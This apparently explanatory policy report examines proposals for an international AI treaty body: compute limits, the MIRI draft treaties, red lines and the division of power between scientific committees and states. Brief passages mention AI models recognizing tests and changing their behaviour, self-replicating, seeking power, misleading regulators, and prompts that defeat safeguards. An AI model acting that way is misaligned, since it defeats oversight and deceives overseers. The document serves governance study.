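# Enforcing AI bans and setting AI safety standards through an international organization: the role of scientific committees

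## What the proposed organization would do

Advocates of an international AI organization propose that governments create it by treaty to ban certain AI systems, set safety requirements for others and check that countries comply. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to ban an AI system. The closest equivalent is the European Union's AI Act, which forbids some uses of AI but applies only to the EU market. Efforts with a wider reach include the AI principles of the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy countries), a G7 code of conduct and a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Many such efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

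Proposals for stronger institutions multiplied in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorted forty-nine proposals for new institutions into seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building and norm-setting, policy coordination, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and the sharing of benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by a team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, described four possible bodies: a commission to build expert consensus, a governance organization to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. Both papers came before the detailed treaty drafts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an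 American research group, published in 2025.

By 2026 the idea had reached the general press. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, made a broader appeal in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They wrote that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI.

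### Four jobs

Most of these proposals combine some or all of four jobs: assessing evidence, setting standards, checking compliance and enforcing prohibitions.

Assessing evidence means working out what AI systems can do, what harm they could cause and how likely that harm is. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments and aims to inform policy without prescribing it. AI already has a similar report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). More than 100 independent experts gave guidance on it, and its writers had full discretion over the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the law blog Inside Privacy. The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, whose preliminary report,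 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), is dated 1 July 2026. Such groups have less research to draw on than climate scientists do. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, while Ho and colleagues found a relative lack of research on the risks of advanced AI.

Setting standards means writing the requirements that a permitted AI system, its developer or a national regulator must meet. The International Civil Aviation Organization does this for air travel. Common standards would spare each country from devising its own and make it easier for companies to operate in several countries. The main worry is that international standard-setting is slow, while a frontier model can be outdated and widely available a year later.

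Verification means gathering evidence on whether a state keeps its obligations. The lightest form is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. A body can also review whether each country has adopted and enforced the right regulations. Inspections of large data centers, comparable to the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), are among the most intrusive forms. Ho and colleagues expected that states would find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

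Enforcing prohibitions means stopping a banned activity, or making a government stop it. Proposals for doing this vary widely in ambition. One that Maas and Villalobos collected would create a "global watchdog agency" with legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build human-level AI. Another would allow the UN Security Council to authorize force in extreme cases. A third, from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, would give an agency a short list of red lines and let it escalate gradually.

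| Job | Existing body with a comparable role | Category in Ho and colleagues | Category in Maas and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building |
| Setting standards | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination of policy and regulation |
| Checking compliance | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization (possibly) | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
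| Enforcing prohibitions | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | No direct counterpart; control of inputs such as chips comes closest | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |

These jobs could be divided among separate organizations, each with its own membership, because a government that welcomes a scientific report may well refuse to admit inspectors. The remaining categories in the two surveys, such as joint research and shared access to AI, matter here mostly as incentives. For example, a state might accept inspections in exchange for technology it could not build itself.

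### Prohibitions, standards and training compute

A prohibition forbids anyone to build, train or use a class of AI system, while a safety standard allows the activity on conditions. For example, a treaty could prohibit training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation, and a developer would breach it by training such a model at all. If the treaty instead set a safety standard, a developer could train such a model, but only after outside auditors had examined the model and the company's security and management. An inspector would have to check how the developer went about the work.

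Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty of the second type. Its auditors would answer to a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and several other governments have set up such institutes or similar bodies. Under the proposal, the institutes could order a pause in development if they found the risks unacceptable.

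A safety standard that no developer can meet works as a ban. This could happen with AI. The UK institute said in 2024 that its tests could not certify a system as safe, so a rule that required proof of safety would have stopped every model it covered, at least with the testing methods of that time. Some proposals are designed to have this effect. Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors, for instance, would forbid development above an "unacceptable risk" line until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

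Many proposals base their rules on a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Each multiplication or addition in this process counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

AI chips are the processors that do this arithmetic. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. According to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress and the public, a GPU is much better than an ordinary processor at performing many calculations at the same time. A leading chip carries out roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, ten thousand chips would together carry out 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶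 FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. A real run would take longer, since chips seldom work at full speed.

Compute appeals to regulators because large training runs need large data centers and chips from a supply chain with few companies. Only one firm, the Dutch company ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Training compute also tends to rise with a model's capabilities, so a compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a rule applies) can serve as a first filter for models that may be dangerous. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carry "systemic risk". The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to an estimate from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as reported by Inside Privacy.

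Compute is only an indirect measure of how dangerous an AI system is. The link between compute and capability is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature, and better algorithms let developers get the same performance with less compute.

### The parts of a treaty organization

Most treaty organizations have a similar structure. For example, Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's member states are the governments that have joined the treaty.

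Every member state has a seat and one vote in the conference, which normally meets once a year. (Many treaties call this assembly the conference of the parties.) The conference sets the budget, elects the council, appoints the head of the staff and makes the organization's final decisions on compliance. It tries to decide substantive matters by consensus. If that fails, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and looks for a compromise. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

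The executive council is smaller and handles business between conferences. In the OPCW, it has 41 member states, which serve two-year terms. Seats are divided by region, and some of each region's seats normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee seats for the countries where the leading developers work. When doubts arise about a member's compliance, the council consults that government and can ask it to correct the problem by a set date.

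The secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors. It carries out verification and reports to the council any problems it cannot resolve. Its members may not take instructions from any government.

The scientific committee, a group of experts who assess evidence for the organization, has a more modest role. Under other treaties, such committees' powers range from giving advice to making binding decisions. The Chemical Weapons Convention names the conference, the council and the secretariat as its organs, and leaves the conference to arrange for a Scientific Advisory Board. The board's members serve as individuals and give specialized advice, but they have no vote on what the organization does.

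None of these organs governs companies directly. A treaty binds states, and each state has to bind the companies and people under its authority. Under *Article VII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state must forbid people and firms on its territory to do anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and must back this with criminal law that also covers its citizens abroad. Each government must also name a national authority to deal with the treaty's organization, the OPCW. The OPCW explains that these duties matter all the more because its inspections cover private chemical firms as well as government sites.

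An AI treaty would also have to be enforced through national governments, since private companies build most of the leading models. If a company trained a prohibited model, the organization would take the matter up with the company's government, which would have to prosecute. This could fail if the government secretly sponsored the forbidden work, or if it passed the right law but didn't enforce it. The organization would have no such route to a company in a country that never joined.

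### The case for an international body, and the alternatives

Supporters point out that a dangerous AI system built anywhere could do harm everywhere, because software crosses borders easily, and so do the effects of a cyberattack or an engineered disease. A country with excellent AI laws is therefore still exposed to developers in a country with none. For this reason, Ho and colleagues suggest that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even within a country's own borders.

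A second argument concerns competition between states. Suppose two rivals think mandatory testing would make AI safer but expect it to delay their companies by six months. Each would accept the delay if the other did, but not alone, because the other might use those months to pull ahead commercially or militarily. A treaty could let both require testing at the same time, provided each could check that the other was complying. Scholefield and colleagues add the practical point that verification would need several countries to cooperate anyway, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

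Few supporters think companies can regulate themselves adequately. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter of September 2026, according to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026).

Several alternatives to a new treaty body already exist. National rules often spread without a treaty, as when companies change their products worldwide to comply with European law. The few countries that control the supply of advanced chips can restrict exports. Some lawyers hold that existing international law already covers AI, and others would extend the work of existing agencies. Maas and Villalobos, who describe these alternatives, also warn that states have recently tended to adapt old institutions and sign nonbinding agreements. A proposal for a new treaty body goes against this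 trend.

Critics also object to the body itself. Many proposals take the IAEA as their model, but the IAEA took decades to acquire its powers. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961 and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. An AI body that grew at that pace would come too late for the systems its advocates fear. Other critics doubt that states would agree to such close oversight, or think the nuclear comparison is misleading because AI has so many ordinary uses. Others fear that central control would entrench the companies that are already ahead. States may also stay out because they suspect rivals of cheating in secret or fear that inspectors will steal their secrets.

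Current politics gives the skeptics some support. In September 2026 the United States rejected global controls while China was open to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may be politically feasible only in a crisis.

Much of the disagreement is about how well a country can defend itself. Ho and colleagues argue that an international governance organization may be valuable if advanced AI poses risks of global scope and no country's own technical defenses are enough. If a government can patch its software and block an attack, it can tolerate some carelessness abroad, and national rules plus voluntary cooperation may be enough. The case for common rules is much stronger when a government can't protect itself this way. Export controls help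 in the meantime, but they can't reassure rivals because they don't restrain the country that imposes them.

### Facts and choices

Any such organization would have to make decisions that involve both science and politics. Specialists separate risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how bad a harm is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. For example, risk assessment would cover whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, which is a factual question even if it is hard to test. Risk management would include deciding whether the medical advances the same model might bring are worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster, a choice that experiments can't settle.

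Setting a single number in a treaty can require both a scientific estimate and a policy decision. To set a compute threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, somebody has to estimate what models of that size can do, and somebody has to decide how much danger to accept and how much useful work to give up. Deciding when to introduce a rule also requires both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Scientists can report how strong the evidence is, but governments have to decide how much evidence they need before they act.

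The organization's whole design therefore depends on which decisions are factual questions for scientists to settle and which are choices about acceptable risk that belong to governments.

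## Writing a prohibition that can be applied

The wording of a ban determines which factual questions scientists have to answer. A limit on training compute requires them to count operations, while a ban on dangerous abilities requires them to design tests and judge the results.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) sets out the requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover cases that need no regulation (over-inclusiveness) or miss cases that do (under-inclusiveness), and it should be precise, understandable, flexible and easy to apply. These aims conflict. A numerical threshold is easy to apply but will cover some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, while a phrase such as "dangerous AI" fits the purpose better but leaves every case open to dispute.

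### Superintelligence in the MIRI drafts

The two drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would set up different bodies. The agency draft, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. The coalition draft would create a Coalition Technical Body to serve a group of states led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the text of the coalition draft and a commentary on it.

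The coalition draft forbids member states from developing superintelligence by any means. It defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." No inspector could apply this definition to a planned training run, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing the finished model would be too late, since the treaty exists to stop anyone from building such a model.

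The draft avoids this problem with a presumption that any developer who exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors then have to establish only the size of the training run and the lack of authorization. The clause offers no way to rebut the presumption, so a company with a large but harmless project has to get authorization first.

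The draft's definition of AI is deliberately broad. Scher and colleagues concede that it may need narrowing to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition, but they worry that banning only machine learning would push researchers toward another route to superintelligence.

### Limits on training compute

Both drafts forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is further training of a model after its initial training. Both drafts also require governments to report runs above 10²² FLOP before the runs start.

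The drafts differ on how a reported run gets approval. In the coalition draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve it in writing. In the agency draft, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend its review.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed such limits before MIRI did, and also put the upper limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, national regulators would require safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. Miotti's treaty would ban developing, possessing or using AI systems above the upper limit, while the MIRI drafts would let people go on using existing models.

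| Training run | MIRI drafts | Miotti's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 8 × 10²¹ FLOP | Allowed without a report | Allowed with safeguards |
| New model, 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs a report and approval | Allowed with safeguards |
| Post-training of an existing model, 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | Depends on the compute used for the whole model |
| DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden as a new run, but the existing model stays in use | Forbidden, including possession and use |

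The MIRI drafts prohibit post-training with 2 × 10²³ FLOP but allow a larger run from scratch with approval, because post-training may start from a model that is already very capable. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had released the weights (the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of them. A treaty could no longer stop people from running those models, but it could still forbid large modifications.

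DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the leading models because they wanted a margin of safety, partly to allow for better algorithms. The margin is large, since the biggest runs of 2025 probably used a hundred times the limit.

The limits also have to fit the treaty's rules on hardware. The coalition draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, which adds up to 10²² FLOP in a week, 10²³ in about ten weeks and 10²⁴ in two years. An unmonitored cluster is too slow to be much use for breaking the main limit, but even at half speed it could break the post-training limit in about five months.

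The limits also depend on how operations are counted. Miotti's treaty counts operations on 32-bit numbers. The coalition draft converts operations to a 16-bit equivalent or takes the raw total, whichever is higher, so 10²⁴ FLOP may mean different amounts of work in the two texts. The coalition draft's definitions also include no rule for adding up successive runs. If a developer post-trains the same model ten times, using 9 × 10²² FLOP each time, each run is below the limit but the total is nine times the limit. A scientific committee would have to close such gaps.

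*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for thresholds that are a practical compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Arms control offers precedents for numerical limits, such as a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that such numbers prevent disputes over what vaguer words mean.

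An auditor can apply a compute limit without knowing what a model can do, but the limit will wrongly prohibit some large models with narrow uses, such as driving or medicine. Both drafts therefore allow exceptions. The Coalition Technical Body could grant them subject to a veto by the United States or China, and the agency could grant them with a two-thirds vote of its executive council. Deciding on each exception requires judging whether a particular model is dangerous, which is the hard question that a compute limit otherwise avoids.

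A compute limit also misses harm from small models. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a low-compute system in a sensitive job may do more harm than a large model in a laboratory. That is a good reason not to rely on compute limits for AI regulation in general, but it matters less for a ban aimed at superintelligence, as long as superintelligence still takes enormous training runs.

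### Tested capabilities

A treaty could instead ban models that show certain abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate capabilities, and use compute only because it can be known in advance. Some companies already have such rules. Under its safety framework, for instance, OpenAI would halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until the company had specified suitable safeguards.

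Government AI safety institutes or outside auditors could apply such a ban if they had full access to the model. The scientific committee would have to choose the tests, set the failing score and decide how hard testers must try to bring out hidden abilities. If the biology test is strict, the ban might wrongly cover a model that is mainly useful for vaccine research.

The greater danger is a false pass. Testers may not find the prompt or tool that reveals an ability, and recent models can often recognize a test and change their behavior. Tests also lose value when developers train models to do well on them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that overseers need ways to notice when their tests are failing, as well as new tests to replace them.

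If governments ban a capability without agreeing on a test for it, they are left to argue over which models have it. Miotti's treaty separately forbids human-level AI, defined as human-level performance on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. Governments could easily disagree about whether the leading models of 2026 already meet that definition.

The coalition draft uses capabilities as a second check on training runs that are within the compute limit. The Coalition Technical Body can ask for copies of a model during training and order a pause if it finds worrying abilities. A missed ability does less damage in this arrangement because the model is already below the compute limit.

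### Red lines for uses and behaviors

Some proposals would ban particular uses or behaviors of AI, whatever the size of the model. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

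The campaign doesn't endorse any specific red line, but it gives examples. The uses it lists include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, deploying lethal weapons without meaningful human control, and using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The AI behaviors it lists include self-replicating without human authorization and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Another example is a ban on any AI system that people can't immediately shut down after losing control of it.

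A ban on a use restrains people. Police and regulators can apply it much as they apply other laws, by finding out who did what, but they will often act after the harm and may never learn about a government's secret uses. A ban on a behavior instead restrains the system's design and requires the developer to show in advance that the system won't behave in the forbidden way, even if a user tries to trick it.

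Scientists from China and Western countries proposed bans on behavior at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No AI system should unduly increase its own power and influence.
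- No AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The last red line protects the others, since a model that can fool its testers makes every other test result doubtful. The signatories place the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* likewise asks developers to convince their national authorities that their systems won't cross such lines. Red lines on behavior still require thresholds to identify which systems need checking, and the Beijing statement calls for governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or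 capability.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with power-seeking, which is much harder to define. It suggests defining power-seeking as an action that substantially increases the system's ability to achieve goals in the future. That definition could also cover an assistant that installs a useful program. The article recommends agreeing first on clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then using case studies to narrow the gray area between them. A scientific committee could do much of this work.

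Even a ban on self-replication is unclear in some cases. Suppose a company's AI writes nearly all the code for its successor and an employee approves the result. IDAIS requires both human approval and human assistance, and experts could disagree about whether the employee's approval counts as assistance.

The OECD article concludes that developers of many current language models probably can't prove that their systems will stay within a given red line, because they don't understand the models' internal workings well enough and users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. Requiring such proof today would therefore amount to banning these models, including many that would never have crossed the line. If regulators accepted ordinary testing instead, they would miss behavior that the tests didn't trigger.

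Experts agree more readily on the areas of concern than on the wording of a prohibition. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes workshop discussions that identified seven areas for red lines, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The specific lines drew notable support but not full consensus.

### Research methods

A compute limit doesn't stop researchers from finding methods that need less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven. They conclude that a treaty also has to restrict research.

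The coalition draft covers research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers the design and manufacture of better AI chips, and training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities. One division of the Coalition Technical Body, with a representative from each member state, would classify this research as either "controlled", which governments would monitor, or "banned", which they would forbid.

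Only specialists could apply such a rule, and they would have to predict where an idea might lead. The draft permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, but many methods are useful for both these applications and general-purpose models. A more efficient way to train a diagnostic model might work just as well for a general-purpose one, so banning it could block useful medicine. The specialists would also miss work that researchers keep secret.

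Governments and scientists have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons was secret unless officials chose to release it. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous genetic experiments. These precedents show that experts can define which research to restrict. But the Asilomar biologists could name particular experiments, while the coalition draft restricts much of what an entire field is trying to do.

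For training runs above 10²² FLOP, the coalition draft allows developers to use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors can then check the code against the list instead of having to judge whether a new idea is dangerous. The disadvantage is that even harmless new techniques have to wait for approval.

### Purpose and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention based the ban on how a chemical is meant to be used. Article II, in the text published by the OPCW, treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The ban therefore allows a water company to store tonnes of chlorine but forbids an army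 to put it into shells.

The convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers those with more, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses widely. A chemical doesn't have to be on a list to be illegal as a weapon.

This arrangement worked for the Novichoks, a group of Soviet nerve agents. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them off the original lists, partly for fear of spreading knowledge of a new weapon. In 2018, attackers used one against a former Russian agent in Salisbury, England. Member states didn't agree to list Novichoks until November 2019, but the attack was already illegal because the ban covers any toxic chemical used to harm people. Listing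 added duties to declare facilities and admit inspectors.

Scientists have a narrower question to answer under the lists than under the purpose test. Under the Schedule 1 criteria set out in OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019), experts consider whether anyone has developed or used a chemical as a weapon, or whether it poses a high risk for other reasons, such as a close resemblance to a listed agent. Many entries cover whole families of chemicals, which the OPCW says gives broader control without naming every substance.

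Under the purpose test, a weapon made from an unlisted chemical may be illegal, but inspectors are less likely to find it. *The CWC Schedules* (Costanzi, Crowley and Dando, 2023) noted that inspectors and official laboratories concentrate on listed chemicals. Several known types of agent were still missing from the lists, including nearly all chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The paper also asked member states, 26 years after the convention took effect, to develop guidelines for applying the "types and quantities" rule.

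A purpose test would suit some AI bans, such as one on using AI to design weapons. Investigators could apply it if they could see messages, contracts or other evidence of intent. It would probably miss anyone who hid their purpose well, and it could wrongly catch defensive researchers whose work resembles an attack.

A purpose test would not work as the main rule against superintelligence, because the drafters fear that a company with entirely peaceful aims could pass it and still cause disaster by creating superintelligence accidentally. MIRI's presumption avoids this problem by making the company's real intentions irrelevant. It also resembles the "types and quantities" rule, under which thousands of tonnes of nerve agent are evidence of a weapons program, whatever the owner claims. The coalition draft treats excessive compute similarly.

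### Loopholes and outdated limits

Critics of all these rules can cite a long record of failure. A rule relies on a proxy when it uses something measurable to stand for the real concern. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a legal article about rules for new technology, describes what happens when the proxy stops serving the rule's purpose.

In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth." The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing a full circle. Under the usual reading of the agreement, the missile was never in orbit, so the ban didn't cover it. The Soviets didn't accept a ban on such missiles until 1979.

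Technology can also undermine a rule without anyone trying to evade it. In 1991, the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts, ordinary computers soon passed that limit. The government raised it six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85 billion. By then, buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The limit therefore did little to restrict access to computing power, but it stayed in force until 2006.

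Rules can also fail by covering too much. In 2011, Nevada defined self-driving cars so broadly that its new law applied to ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

An AI treaty could fail in similar ways. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on licenses for models above certain compute limits. A laboratory could train several models just below a limit, partly on gray-market chips, and show its auditors paperwork for each one. It could then merge the models into a more capable system. It could also let a small model do far more computation when answering each question, which adds nothing to the model's training compute.

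The coalition draft closes some of these gaps. It would restrict research into training methods that evade the compute limits, and would track chips. But it defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's internal numbers through search or learning, so a laboratory that averaged the numbers of several finished models could argue that it had not trained anything. The draft's definition of frontier methods also leaves out techniques such as prompting, which improve results without changing the model.

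Proxies can still be useful despite these examples, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* repeats a well-known defense of them from the philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely." The comparison is limited, though, because a town can tolerate some dangerous driving, while the MIRI drafters believe that even one superintelligence would be too many.

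### A broad ban with adjustable details

The usual reply to this objection is to put a broad prohibition in the treaty and the technical details in annexes that are easier to change. The laboratory that averaged its models could still be in breach of the coalition draft's general ban on developing superintelligence, even if it never exceeded a compute limit. Scher and colleagues kept their numbers in the main text to make the draft concrete, but expect negotiators to revise them. They point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

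*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the rule still works, and updating it quickly. A statement of purpose would help officials decide whether the ban covers the merged model. However, according to the article, there is little empirical evidence on whether such statements work, and agencies often treat required reviews as a formality.

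The chemical weapons case partly supports the reply. The broad ban covered Novichoks before anyone listed them, which a list alone could not have done. But the routine duties to declare and inspect began only with the listing, about 20 years after Western governments had learned of the agents. A broad AI ban would have the same weakness, because governments would have grounds to condemn a new kind of dangerous system but inspectors could not tell from the ban what to look for.

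Broad wording can also be applied too widely. Read literally, a US law against accessing a computer "without authorization" could make it a crime to break a website's terms of service. Prosecutors brought several such cases before courts narrowed the law. Under an AI treaty, a powerful government could use weak evidence to accuse a rival of moving toward superintelligence. The numerical limits reduce this danger because they give both sides something to measure.

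Annexes help only if someone updates them in time. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to comply with the rule and kept selling them there. The Commerce Department took a year to extend the rule to the redesigned chips, even though it could act alone and waived its normal waiting period. An international organization would need its member states to accept each change, unless they had already authorized someone to make it.

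## Dividing authority between scientists and member states

Member states can authorize their scientists to do anything from writing a report to making the final decision. The difference matters most when a rule becomes outdated. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and its scientific committee concludes that better algorithms have made runs of 3 × 10²³ FLOP dangerous too. Whether and how fast the cap comes down depends on which of five arrangements the treaty uses.

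### Five arrangements, from advice to final decisions

Scientists have the least power when they only advise. The committee publishes its conclusion, and the member states decide whether to lower the cap. Governments accept this easily because they give up no authority, and citizens who dislike the outcome know which government to blame. Advice can also help before any treaty exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, drew on the experience of climate change to argue that a shared scientific understanding of a problem is an important first step toward collective action. But governments can ignore the advice. If a company that one of them favors is halfway through a training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, that government can call for more research and try to delay the decision for a year.

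If states may change the cap only on the committee's recommendation, and may reject that recommendation, any change needs the agreement of both. A government could not get the cap raised to help its own company, or lowered to hurt a rival's, without first convincing the committee. The risk is that an evenly split committee would make no recommendation, and the cap would stay at 10²⁴ FLOP even if every government wanted to lower it.

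If the scientists' decision stands unless member states overturn it, inaction favors the scientists. The committee can lower the cap without waiting for governments that are busy or divided. How much power this gives the committee depends on how many votes it takes to overturn a decision. In a council of 15 states, a committee that any single state can overrule is only a little stronger than an adviser, although that state has to object openly. If overruling takes ten votes, the committee usually wins, but as many as nine governments may have to obey a limit they voted to overturn, and some may refuse.

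An emergency power lets the scientists act alone for a limited time, during which no state can stop them. They could lower the cap on the day they discover the problem and give governments a month to confirm the change. The time limit makes the power easier to accept, but a company that expects the states to let the lower cap lapse can postpone its training run until then. The power is much safer for tightening a rule than for relaxing it, because even a brief relaxation would give a company time to train a model that would still exist after the cap came back. At full speed, ten thousand leading chips perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day.

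Scientists have the most power when their decision is final, because no government can then delay a lower cap or trade it for a concession on something else. But nobody can correct the committee if it is wrong, and voters cannot remove it. A government that strongly disagrees can only obey, cheat or leave the treaty. The committee has no police, so even a final decision depends on governments continuing to accept its authority.

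Giving scientists more power can make decisions faster and better informed, but it could also weaken accountability and bind member states to rules they didn't consent to. Speed is unusually important for AI. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think compute thresholds should change as often as every couple of months, but a treaty's conference normally meets once a year. Scientists' knowledge is a weaker reason to give them power than in older fields, because experts still lack reliable tests for dangerous AI.

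A treaty can use different arrangements for different decisions, and several of the AI proposals do.

### The agency draft

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference, an executive council and a technical secretariat.

Every member state has one vote in the conference, which meets at least once a year. The conference sets general policy and the budget, elects council members, and revises the treaty's annexes, but only when the council recommends it. A majority of member states must attend. Article III, as published by If Anyone Builds It, does not specify how large a majority the conference needs for its decisions.

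The council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each have a seat, and the other ten seats are divided among regions and filled by election for two-year terms. No member has a veto. Most decisions need a majority, but it takes two-thirds to appoint or dismiss the director-general, who heads the secretariat, or to grant an exemption from the training limits. Ten votes are two-thirds of 15, so the ten elected members could appoint a director-general even if all five permanent members objected.

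The secretariat's power varies with the decision. The director-general proposes ordinary changes to compute limits, and the council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus. If it fails, a majority of the members present and voting decides. The council needs only ten members to meet, so six governments could change a limit that applies to every member.

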